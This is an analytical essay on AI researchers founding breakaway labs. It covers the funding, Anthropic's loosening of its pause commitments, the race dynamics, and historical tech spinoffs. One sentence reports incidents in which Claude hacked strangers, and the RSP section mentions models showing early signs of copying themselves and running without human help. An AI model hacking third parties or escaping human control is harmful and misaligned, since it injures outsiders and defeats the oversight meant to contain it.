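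SpaceX has good reason not to do this, since it would lose $1.8 billion a year in rent from Reflection. However, The State of AI reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, more than eight times as much. If Anthropic wanted the space, SpaceX might drop Reflection for purely commercial reasons. The short notice period also benefits Reflection, which can move to a cheaper supplier or stop paying if it runs low on money. At the current rate, rent alone would use up the $4.6 billion Reflection has raised in about two and a half years.

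Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding). Britain's Sovereign AI fund took a stake, so at least one of the laboratory's backers may have aims beyond profit or selling chips. But Google, which David Silver left to found the laboratory, also invested and rents it computing power.

### Why the same companies fund so many of them

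Nvidia has put money into all four of these newcomers and into Anthropic. It gains from having more customers, whichever laboratory wins, and new laboratories that buy its chips make it less reliant on a few giants that are designing their own. This weakens the capital argument, because at least one very rich company has a commercial reason to fund researchers who leave. Competition between chip suppliers also helps these researchers. Safe Superintelligence first relied on Google's chips and then made a large deal with Nvidia, so neither supplier could assume that the laboratory had no alternative.

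The same incentive could work against a laboratory that wanted to slow down. Nvidia earns more when its customers train larger models sooner. It may not object to a month of testing, but a founder who proposed leaving a gigawatt of chips idle would be asking Nvidia to forgo sales.

Google's investments matter in a different way because Google is an incumbent that can lose its own staff to breakaways. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values Amazon's notes at $152.8 billion at the offer price. If those notes account for nearly all of Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic, Google's 13.4% is worth about $140 billion. Like its investment in Jeff Dean's company, this stake reduces Google's losses if a competitor succeeds. Suppose a breakaway does $10 billion of damage to its founders' old employer but becomes worth $100 billion. An employer that owns 13% of it gains $13 billion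 and comes out ahead.

Such a stake reduces the damage *D* in the bargaining formula. An employer that expects to buy part of any promising breakaway therefore has less to fear from researchers who threaten to start one, even if they are likely to succeed. OpenAI had no such protection when Anthropic's founders left, and a new laboratory's founders can refuse their old employer's money if somebody else offers enough.

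### Could researchers pay for a laboratory themselves?

Anthropic's share sale made its researchers a possible new source of money for breakaway laboratories. At the offer price of $83, employees' options and stock units were worth about $232.5 billion, according to a calculation from the prospectus in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That is an average of about $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. The six laboratories in FutureSearch's forecast have together raised less than $17 billion.

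The total overstates what employees could spend. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports an average option price of $2.91 a share, so holders would have to pay about $5 billion to buy all the shares their options cover. The total also includes awards that employees have yet to earn by staying, and some of the options may belong to people who have already left. Tax could take about half of the proceeds when employees sell their shares.

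Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026). They must hold the other 55% for longer.

The wealth is also very unevenly spread. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. If so, the remaining 2,500, with no more than $10 million each, together have at most $25 billion, about a tenth of the total. This makes a breakaway easier to organise, because a few dozen of the richest employees could start one without persuading thousands of colleagues to contribute.

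Suppose 50 employees with $100 million each decide to leave together in the spring of 2027. If all their stock has vested, they can sell $45 million each and keep perhaps half after tax. If they invest half of what is left in a new laboratory, it will have about $560 million, nearly as much as Anthropic raised in its second round. With that money, they could hire a team, train small models and write their own safety rules before speaking to an outside investor, and they could bargain with investors from a stronger position than most founders.

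The new laboratory could not reach the frontier this way. At Anthropic's current rate, $560 million pays for about five days of compute. Even if all 600 of the richest employees joined on the same terms, they would have less than $7 billion, or about two months of compute. Like the founders of every other new laboratory, they would soon need Nvidia, Google or another large backer.

The shares also give people reasons to stay, beyond the unvested awards they would normally forfeit by resigning. Those who keep their shares lose money if a rival harms Anthropic, or if they win a safety measure that investors dislike. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. Some would accept that loss, as Drake Thomas said he would, but a group that needs hundreds of signatures must also persuade people who wouldn't.

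These incentives should weaken as employees sell. Someone who has sold $20 million of stock no longer needs the job and has less to lose if the share price falls. Anthropic may therefore find it harder to keep staff after the sale restrictions end, and a threat to resign over safety may be more believable in late 2027 than now.

The money would go much further outside the laboratories. The 50 employees' $560 million could pay 1,100 people $500,000 each for a year to test models, investigate companies or advise governments. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit, and each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their own shares. Donors on this scale could support many more groups like Daniel Kokotajlo's, though a group funded by Anthropic stock might hesitate to recommend anything that would lower its price.

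## Whether the founders' safety commitments last

A few hundred million dollars from rich employees would give a new laboratory time to write its own safety rules. Anthropic's founders had that time too, but in February 2026 the company withdrew its most important promise. If breakaway laboratories usually drift towards the rules of the companies their founders left, founding one does little for safety, and researchers elsewhere have no safer competitor they could threaten to join.

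| Laboratory | Promise | How binding | Status in late 2026 | Reason given for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to push the frontier (2021 to 2023) | Private assurances and cautious public statements | Abandoned by 2024 | None at the time; later, that a leading company has more influence |
| Anthropic | To pause if safety measures fell behind (2023) | Published policy that the board could change | Replaced in February 2026 by promises that depend on competitors | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
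| Safe Superintelligence | To release nothing before a safe superintelligence (2024) | Public statement | Kept so far, but Ilya Sutskever says the plan may change | It may take a long time, and people need to see powerful AI |
| Thinking Machines | To prevent misuse of its models and share its safety methods (2025) | Public statement | No announced change | None |
| Reflection AI | To publish its models and support testing before release (2025) | Public statement | No announced change | None |

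None of these promises is a contract. The laboratories of David Silver, Yann LeCun and Jeff Dean are about a year old at most, so events have not yet tested their founders' intentions.

### The promise not to push the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. Dario Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to build your own with people you trust. In Hirschman's terms, the founders gave up on voice and chose exit. Amodei described the plan in November 2026, saying that a careful company could reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as its own.

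At first, Anthropic's founders worried about speeding up the AI race. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. By its own account, it kept the model for safety research until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, while Claude was still private.

Some people heard a stronger promise in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Someone else who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 came away believing that Anthropic would build models as good as any but release only its second-best. Employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment.

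In early 2024 Claude 3 Opus took the top score on Epoch AI's index. Nobody has published the exact words of the assurances, so it is unclear whether Anthropic broke a promise or its investors heard more than Amodei said. In 2023 the company pitched other investors on a plan to build a model far ahead of any then available, which suggests that the restraint was never firm.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the drift from inside Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned about three months before writing the letter. In his account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as desirable. He joined after Claude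 3 Opus was released, so he must be relying on what others told him about the early stages.

### The promise to pause

The promise to pause was public and much more precise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed at the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed the security it needed before training a level 3 model and the further measures needed before releasing one. It promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply".

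Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It tried to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering a warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test without becoming dangerous.

Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". It said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose AI was about to cause a global catastrophe. Any change to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the policy constrained managers more than the board. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*,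 a statement supporting the British government's request for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of its own.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists how later versions loosened the rules:

- In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had crowded out better testing. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science was too immature to support a precise figure. Early signs of self-copying would now lead to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards.
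- In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. But it dropped its promise to define each new safety level before training models that needed the level below.
- In May 2025 it stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that most of the danger came from misuse by users. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 rules.

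Each change has a sensible reason, but a company invites suspicion when it relaxes a rule days before having to meet it. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* also quotes a footnote from the October 2024 version, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic had rejected that reasoning in its 2023 policy.

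Even so, Anthropic continued to describe the policy in firm terms. The March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls it a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research or work for the public's benefit.

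Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

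Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which a competitor with poor or unknown safety measures is close behind. That case could arise soon, because Anthropic has told investors that it may be close to having such a model, and OpenAI is not far behind. Under the February terms, Anthropic would probably not be obliged to wait.

It took on new duties in exchange. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and have outsiders review any report that hides important details about its most capable models. It may not use agreements to stop departing staff from raising safety concerns. These duties help outsiders and people who resign warn the public about a danger, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

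Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls several years of conversations in which Anthropic employees never described the commitments as depending on what other companies did. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, anyone who had turned down another job because of that promise could not recover what they had given up.

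The reason Anthropic gave has some force. It gave up the promise because it expected a careless competitor to force it to choose between pausing and falling behind. But the company conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen".

### Commitments Anthropic kept at a cost

In the same week, Anthropic kept a different commitment at much greater risk. It had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. Officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool.

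Anthropic still refused when the Pentagon's deadline expired on 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Employees of Google and OpenAI had published a letter supporting Anthropic, which said the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably retaliation for its public statements.

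Anthropic turned out to be able to afford the refusal, because its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. But its leaders could not have known that in February, when they risked losing many large customers who also work for the military. Their decision is the best evidence that the founders will accept serious losses for a principle. However, the principle concerned how customers use Claude. Anthropic could uphold it and still keep up with OpenAI, whereas it would have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused training for a long time.

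Anthropic came closer to sacrificing its competitive position when it delayed Claude Mythos. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners who defend computer systems against attack. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so the defenders' head start was useful but short. Anthropic could presumably use Mythos in its own research throughout the delay, in which case it gave up more in sales than in research progress.

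In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment work, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The delay resembles what the 2023 policy had promised, except that no rule now required it and the company chose its length.

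Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on improving future ones. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer so small that he was almost speechless (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The waits would total 84 days under his optimistic assumption that Claude would take six more generations to reach a dangerous level.

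The law Amodei outlined in the same essay would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days per model. Anthropic is therefore offering to wait less than a quarter as long on its own as it would if its competitors had to wait too. That gap is a rough measure of how much competition limits its restraint.

### Safe Superintelligence and the open laboratories

When Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, he said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then. Safe Superintelligence said its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

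He softened this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take longer than expected, and because he saw value in having powerful AI out where people could see it. He also said the company would release its system gradually even under the original plan. Both reasons for changing the plan would suit an investor who wanted some revenue, but neither is an investor's demand. A year later the company still had not released anything, so in practice it has kept the promise.

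Thinking Machines promised in February 2025 to prevent misuse of the models it released while leaving users as much freedom as possible. It also said it would share safety methods with the industry, and code and data with outside alignment researchers. Reflection argued in October 2025 that open development lets more people examine a model's risks, and also calls for testing before release and research on preventing misuse. Neither company promised to pause or to stay behind the frontier.

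Both laboratories have since released models that anyone can download. Outside researchers can study these models closely, but users can retrain them to remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that the misuse tests for a level 3 model might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the company released the model for download. The danger is limited for now because Inkling was about a year behind the best models. If either laboratory caught up, it would have to choose between releasing its models for download and preventing misuse.

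### Whether breakaways speed up the race

Anthropic's harshest critics think that founding the company made AI more dangerous. Several belong to effective altruism, a movement that supplied some of the company's early money and staff. One charge is that the founders never put safety first. At OpenAI, Amodei's group built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of Anthropic's seven founders helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed competitors that spending more on compute would reliably improve their models.

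Most of that happened before the founders left, so it is evidence about the founders rather than about breakaway labs. The race that followed ChatGPT also began while Anthropic was holding back Claude's release. The biggest change in the pace of frontier AI development came later, with OpenAI's first reasoning models. OpenAI might have moved more slowly without competition from Anthropic, but nobody can test that.

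The case against Anthropic is stronger for 2026, when its models were often the best available. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by letting Chinese companies train on its models' output, and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called in September for a slowdown, his company was winning the race.

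A new competitor can also reduce the time others spend on safety. Suppose a laboratory is ten months ahead of its nearest competitor and will spend half its lead, five months, on testing. If a breakaway company then gets to within two months of it, the laboratory will test for only one month, even if the breakaway is more careful than anyone else. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, whose real strategy, in CA23's view, is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 predicts that this lead will be less than a month.

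Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its image. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the list and Amodei's reply. Four items concern the AI race: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Claude taking the lead in 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated the call to slow down.

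Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause from its safety policy. It also handles legal requirements in documents separate from that policy, including a "frontier compliance framework". Calvin calls this framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. One such legal requirement is California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company has a reason to promise less when breaking a promise can lead to a fine. Amodei defended both the withdrawal and the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

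The last three items are about how Anthropic deals with the government and the public. It told Congress that a misconfigured system had caused incidents in which Claude hacked strangers, an explanation it later walked back. It said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law. Amodei took responsibility for all three and agreed that the company could have handled them better.

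### The race to the top

Amodei's main reply to all such criticism is the "race to the top", in which a company at or near the frontier shows that responsible practices are possible, and market-like forces then push other companies to adopt them. He says it does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei describes several of these forces. Competitors can use safety techniques once a company has published them. Good practices attract good researchers, so other companies have to match those practices to recruit. He advises new staff to add to this pressure by telling the companies they turned down why they did so. Customers and journalists can create similar pressure, and detailed reports on risk help the public and lawmakers oversee every company. Amodei thinks people underestimate these effects because they are scattered. He argues that together they could make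 the total risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

He admits a tension, since a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this but that its record supports the strategy. Besides the Pentagon dispute and the Mythos delay, he points to its strict biology filters, its support for SB 53 and chip export controls, its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and the gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, though he thinks other considerations partly forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

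Amodei also wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind without losing all its influence, and the argument for staying in front is weaker than the company's comment about second place suggests.

Anthropic's rivals have copied some of its safety practices. OpenAI and DeepMind published safety policies soon after Anthropic did, though the British government had asked for them. The practice outlasted that pressure. In October 2026, OpenAI was still running safety tests and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it failed them. SB 53 has also made part of the practice a legal duty in California, so that part no longer depends on companies' goodwill.

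Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is only three months old, too recent to show whether it will last.

Competitors have been slower to copy practices that lose customers. Amodei says some of them use the strictness of Anthropic's biology filters as a selling point for their own models. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of joining Anthropic's refusal. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails when Anthropic delayed training in November, but echoing the call requires much less of a company than delaying its own training.

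Weaker rules can also spread, because companies can more easily defend an exception when their most safety-minded competitor has allowed itself one. Anthropic added its footnote about careless competitors in October 2024. In February 2025, DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if other companies took similar ones. In April, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There is no sign that DeepMind or OpenAI copied Anthropic, and all three may have been responding to the same competition.

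Zarkesh thinks the strategy has failed for another reason. Anthropic justifies advancing the frontier by saying it doesn't trust others to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. He told former colleagues that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you want to influence, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

His example is OpenAI's decision in November to publish how well its base models predict text, which is among the most closely guarded information at any laboratory. Zarkesh saw this as a goodwill gesture, made without assurance that others would reciprocate, and complained that Amodei gave it only one sentence in his essay. He conceded that OpenAI might favour a slowdown based on this measure out of self-interest. Distrust also did not stop Altman from matching the promise on evaluators. Distrust could matter more in negotiating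 a joint slowdown, where each company must believe that the others will follow the spirit of the agreement.

### Investors, competition or a change of mind

If investors' demands had caused these changes, companies would tend to loosen their rules when they needed money, and a laboratory with a rich owner would keep its promises better. OpenAI's restructurings fit this pattern, since investors wrote deadlines into their terms. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause does not fit well, because it came less than two weeks after the company raised $30 billion, at the $380 billion valuation mentioned in *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), and the company's largest investors could not vote for directors. Google needs no outside investors, yet it dropped its weapons pledge, and DeepMind said the value of its safety measures depended on what others did.

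Investors may still have an indirect effect. In 2025, when Anthropic was considering money from Gulf states, Amodei told staff that the prospect of further investment gives backers some soft power. Investors pay most for a company at the frontier, so a company that expects to raise more money has a reason to stay there even if nobody asks it to. Of the founders' commitments, the early restraint about pushing the frontier is the most likely to have been weakened in this way, because Anthropic had little income when it abandoned that restraint.

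A change of mind about the danger would explain the revisions Anthropic made in response to new evidence, such as its finding that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. But between 2023 and 2026 its leaders became more worried about how fast AI was advancing, and Amodei began calling for a slowdown, yet the company weakened its promise to pause. If only the evidence of danger had mattered, that promise should have become firmer.

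Anthropic changed its view of what it would achieve by pausing alone, which is a belief about competitors. Zarkesh warns that people inside the company may find it hard to judge such questions fairly. Employees who think of themselves as altruists have a strong motive to believe that the world needs Anthropic in the lead, and he says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

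Competition is the explanation that best fits the record. If it is the cause, companies with different owners and sources of money should weaken their safety promises at about the same time and make them conditional on what their rivals do. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all did this between October 2024 and April 2025. The incumbents' record therefore suggests that Anthropic's funding was not the main problem, and that a breakaway with more patient investors would probably have loosened its rules too. But breakaways add to the competition, so they may be partly to blame for the incumbents' weaker promises as well as their own.

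If safety commitments fail because of competition, a better charter or a more generous donor would not protect a new laboratory's promise to slow down. A law that applied to every developer might, because no company would fall behind its competitors by obeying it. Amodei still makes one unconditional promise to stop. In his November essay, he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", a judgment that Anthropic alone would make.

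## Chip and software companies that small teams left and challenged

For much of Silicon Valley's history, a few engineers could quit and be selling a competing product about a year later. If the cost of compute is what weakened AI researchers' threat to leave, employers in these cheaper industries should have given in more often to employees who wanted changes. Five well-known departures offer mixed support for this at best.

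| Departure | People | Money at the start | Time to a competing product | Reason for leaving | What the old employer or owner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shockley Semiconductor to Fairchild, 1957 | 8 | about $1.4m from a camera company | 5 to 10 months | William Shockley's management and choice of product | Kept Shockley in charge, then sold the company in 1960 |
| Atari to Activision, 1979 | 4 designers and a chief executive from outside | under $1m from venture capital | about a year | No royalties or credit | Sued, and later paid its remaining designers more |
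| Facebook to Signal, 2018 | 1, who joined a team of at most 7 | $50m of his own | none, as Signal already had an app | Plans for advertising in WhatsApp | Delayed its plans but did not drop them |
| Node.js to io.js, 2014 | a handful of leading contributors | almost none | about six weeks | Slow releases and one company's control | Agreed to shared governance in 2015 |
| OpenOffice.org to LibreOffice, 2010 | dozens of contributors | €50,000 to set up a foundation | four months | Distrust of the new owner, Oracle | Refused to join, then gave the project away in 2011 |

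### The eight who left Shockley

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, ran a laboratory in California for Arnold Beckman's instrument company. Eight young scientists there, including Gordon Moore, came to find him impossible to work for. In *The Accidental Entrepreneur*, Moore recalls a secret project that divided the staff and an order that everyone take a lie-detector test over a minor problem. Shockley also dropped the cheap silicon transistor he had set out to build and switched to an obscure device called a four-layer diode.

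The eight complained before they quit, telling Beckman in May 1957 that they could no longer work under Shockley. Beckman agreed to hire a new manager and sharply reduce Shockley's powers, according to PBS's *The Traitorous Eight Traitorously Leave Shockley Semiconductor* (1999). Two months later he changed his mind, because he feared that losing that authority would ruin Shockley's career, and told the eight to accept the situation or leave. They resigned that September.

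Beckman was probably not thinking about a new competitor when he refused. By Moore's account, even the eight had not considered starting a company. They wrote to a New York investment bank to ask whether an employer might hire them all, and the bankers told them to start their own company.

The bankers approached more than 30 companies, and all of them refused without meeting the scientists. The Financial Times (2007) reported that Fairchild Camera and Instrument, which made aerial cameras, finally lent $1.4 million in return for an option to buy the new company for $3 million, which it soon used. Each of the eight founders put in $500, about a month's salary, while the loan came to roughly 29 years' salary for each of them. They were therefore as dependent on a corporate backer as the founders of today's breakaway laboratories.

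Catching up was much easier in 1957. Laws (2017) writes in *Fairchild Semiconductor* that the founders equipped a laboratory and brought out a line of transistors in five months. Jay Last, another of the eight, remembered it taking from October until the following summer. Either way, Fairchild had a product to sell in less time than most AI start-ups would need to install their chips.

Shockley kept working on his diode but never made a profit, and Beckman sold the operation in 1960, according to the Computer History Museum's *1956*. When the eight left, they did enormous harm to Beckman's company but did not change how Shockley ran the laboratory. The only concession they won came from Beckman in May, before they had anywhere else to go.

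### Disagreement as a cause of new companies

Fairchild then lost its own people in the same way. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) counts 24 chip companies that came out of Fairchild, including Intel and AMD. It also examines why employees founded 13 leading Silicon Valley chip companies between 1957 and 1986. Twelve followed a dispute over strategy or management, and the other followed personal tensions. People left because their managers undervalued integrated circuits, a new owner or chief executive had taken over, or they had received too few shares, and none left because they thought a product was dangerous.

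Most of the 13 companies also had backers. Klepper and Thompson give the source of money for 12 of them. Only AMD started with what they call minimal capital, and the other 11 relied on venture capitalists, investment banks or established companies such as Exxon and Olivetti.

Klepper and Thompson built a model of how such disputes lead to new companies. A firm's managers choose a strategy *x* and want it to be as close as possible to the best one, θ, which none of them knows. The firm is worth

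*A* − (θ − *x*)²,

so missing the best strategy by twice as much costs four times as much. Each manager estimates θ from what they have seen, and the firm follows a weighted average of the estimates. If a manager's own estimate differs from the firm's strategy by Δ, that manager thinks the strategy is costing the firm Δ². The manager leaves once Δ² reaches *k*, the cost of organising a new firm.

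Suppose the cost of entry, *k*, is $100 million, and a difference in strategy costs $1 million times the square of its size in units. Managers then put up with any disagreement smaller than ten units. If *k* falls to $1 million, they will leave over a single unit. Cheaper entry leads to more departures, but the extra ones are all over smaller disagreements.

Klepper and Thompson's model is better at explaining why people leave than whether their threats to leave work. The weights in the average are fixed, so the firm never gives more weight to a manager who is about to leave. The model also assumes that the dissenter is better informed than the others, who don't realize this. Someone who is merely overconfident, or who thinks the firm is too cautious, would have just as much reason to leave.

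The case studies rely on historical accounts and the founders' own testimony, and founders have reason to remember leaving over a disagreement about ideas more readily than leaving to get rich. The studies also omit every dispute in which the employer gave in and nobody left.

Fairchild's owners had been losing people to low-cost competitors for ten years, but they still did not share enough of the profits with those who remained. The head of production, Charles Sporck, left for National Semiconductor in 1967, partly because the parent company gave out few shares. Robert Noyce and Moore left to found Intel the next year. Laws writes that the parent company had given the chip business too few shares to keep important employees. Moore blamed distant control by an East Coast company.

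### Four designers at Atari

In 1979 one person could make a whole video game, from the idea to the sound effects. David Crane, a designer at Atari, calculated from an internal sales memo that games he and three colleagues had made brought in 60% of the company's $100 million in cartridge sales. Crane earned $20,000 a year, according to *The History Of Activision* (Fleming, 2007).

The Digital Antiquarian (2014) recounts that one of the four, Alan Miller, drew up a contract like those of authors and musicians, which would have given him royalties and put his name on the box. Atari's chief executive, Ray Kassar, refused, and Crane says Kassar told them they mattered no more than the workers who put cartridges into boxes. The four founded Activision with less than $1 million from a venture capital firm, and their first games were on sale in 1980.

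The designers had earned Atari $60 million in sales, so a 1% royalty would have cost it only $600,000 a year. Refusing risked losing them. By the earlier formula, Kassar should have agreed even if he saw only a small chance that they would leave and compete.

Kassar may have thought there was no risk in letting programmers leave. Nobody had published games for another company's console, and programmers who had quit before had come back as contractors. Managers at AI companies, unlike Kassar, have had Anthropic as an example for years.

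Atari sued Activision in 1980 and pursued the case for two years. It also began paying its remaining designers bonuses linked to sales, reportedly after more of them left for a second start-up, Imagic. The departures therefore probably won more money for the people who stayed, but an employer can pay more without changing what it makes or how carefully it makes it.

### Why a new company can hurt more than a rival

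The best measurements of how much departures hurt a firm come from law firms, where lawyers can set up on their own with very little money. In *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (2009), a draft of an article published in 2012, Campbell, Ganco and colleagues used US Census Bureau records covering every legal services firm in ten large states for more than ten years. They followed employees from one firm to the next and compared each firm's revenue per employee with its own results in other years.

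A firm's revenue per employee fell by $269 when an employee left for a new firm, or about $23,000 in total at an average firm of 85 people. It did not change significantly when an employee left for an established firm. The loss was far larger when senior people left for new firms. It was about $193,000 for an employee earning between $100,000 and $300,000, and about $1 million for one earning between $300,000 and $5 million.

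Campbell and colleagues attribute the difference to what people can take with them. Lawyers who start a firm can bring colleagues and clients and rebuild their old practice, while those who join an established firm have to fit in with its clients and ways of working.

The employees whose departure could hurt a firm most were the least likely to leave. A 35-year-old man with ten years at the firm had an estimated 5.8% chance of leaving in a given year if he earned $100,000, and 3.8% if he earned $300,000. If he did leave, his chance of joining a new firm was 16.6% at the lower salary and 21.8% at the higher one. Campbell and colleagues think firms keep such people by sharing more of the profits with them. These employees seem to have had bargaining power and used it to get higher pay.

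These results may partly reflect firms losing partners because they were already in trouble, and comparing each firm with itself in other years does not fully rule this out. To exclude mergers, Campbell and colleagues also dropped firms that lost more than 20 people in one pay band to new firms or to established ones in a year. This removed the mass walkouts that would matter most to an AI laboratory.

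Campbell and colleagues' reasoning applies to AI better than their numbers do. Like Rajan and Zingales, they think employees' power depends on whether employees can recreate elsewhere what the firm gives them. Lawyers need little beyond colleagues and clients, who can follow them. An AI researcher also needs a large computing cluster, which an established competitor can provide on the first day and a new company usually cannot. So in AI, unlike in law, departures to rivals may hurt a company more than departures to new companies, at least for the first few years.

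### Brian Acton and Signal

Of the people in the table, Brian Acton had the motive closest to safety. He and Jan Koum built WhatsApp as a messaging service without advertising and sold it to Facebook in 2014 for about $19 billion. Facebook later wanted to show targeted advertisements in the app. Acton proposed charging heavy users a tiny fee instead, but Facebook's managers told him this would not bring in enough money.

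Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, left Facebook in September 2017. He told Forbes a year later that leaving before the last of his shares had vested cost him about $850 million. His contract entitled him to those shares early if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp without the founders' consent. Facebook's lawyers disputed that the clause applied, saying the company was only exploring the idea, and he did not fight them.

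In February 2018 Acton put $50 million into a new non-profit foundation for Signal, an encrypted messaging app that Moxie Marlinspike had already built with a team that never exceeded seven people. That sum would pay for about half a day of Anthropic's compute. But a messaging app with tens of millions of users is not especially cheap to run. In 2023 Signal expected to be spending about $50 million a year by 2025.

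Thompson and Chen point out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that employees often start companies to continue something their employer is giving up. Acton fits this description, and so would a researcher who resigned because a laboratory had withdrawn a safety promise.

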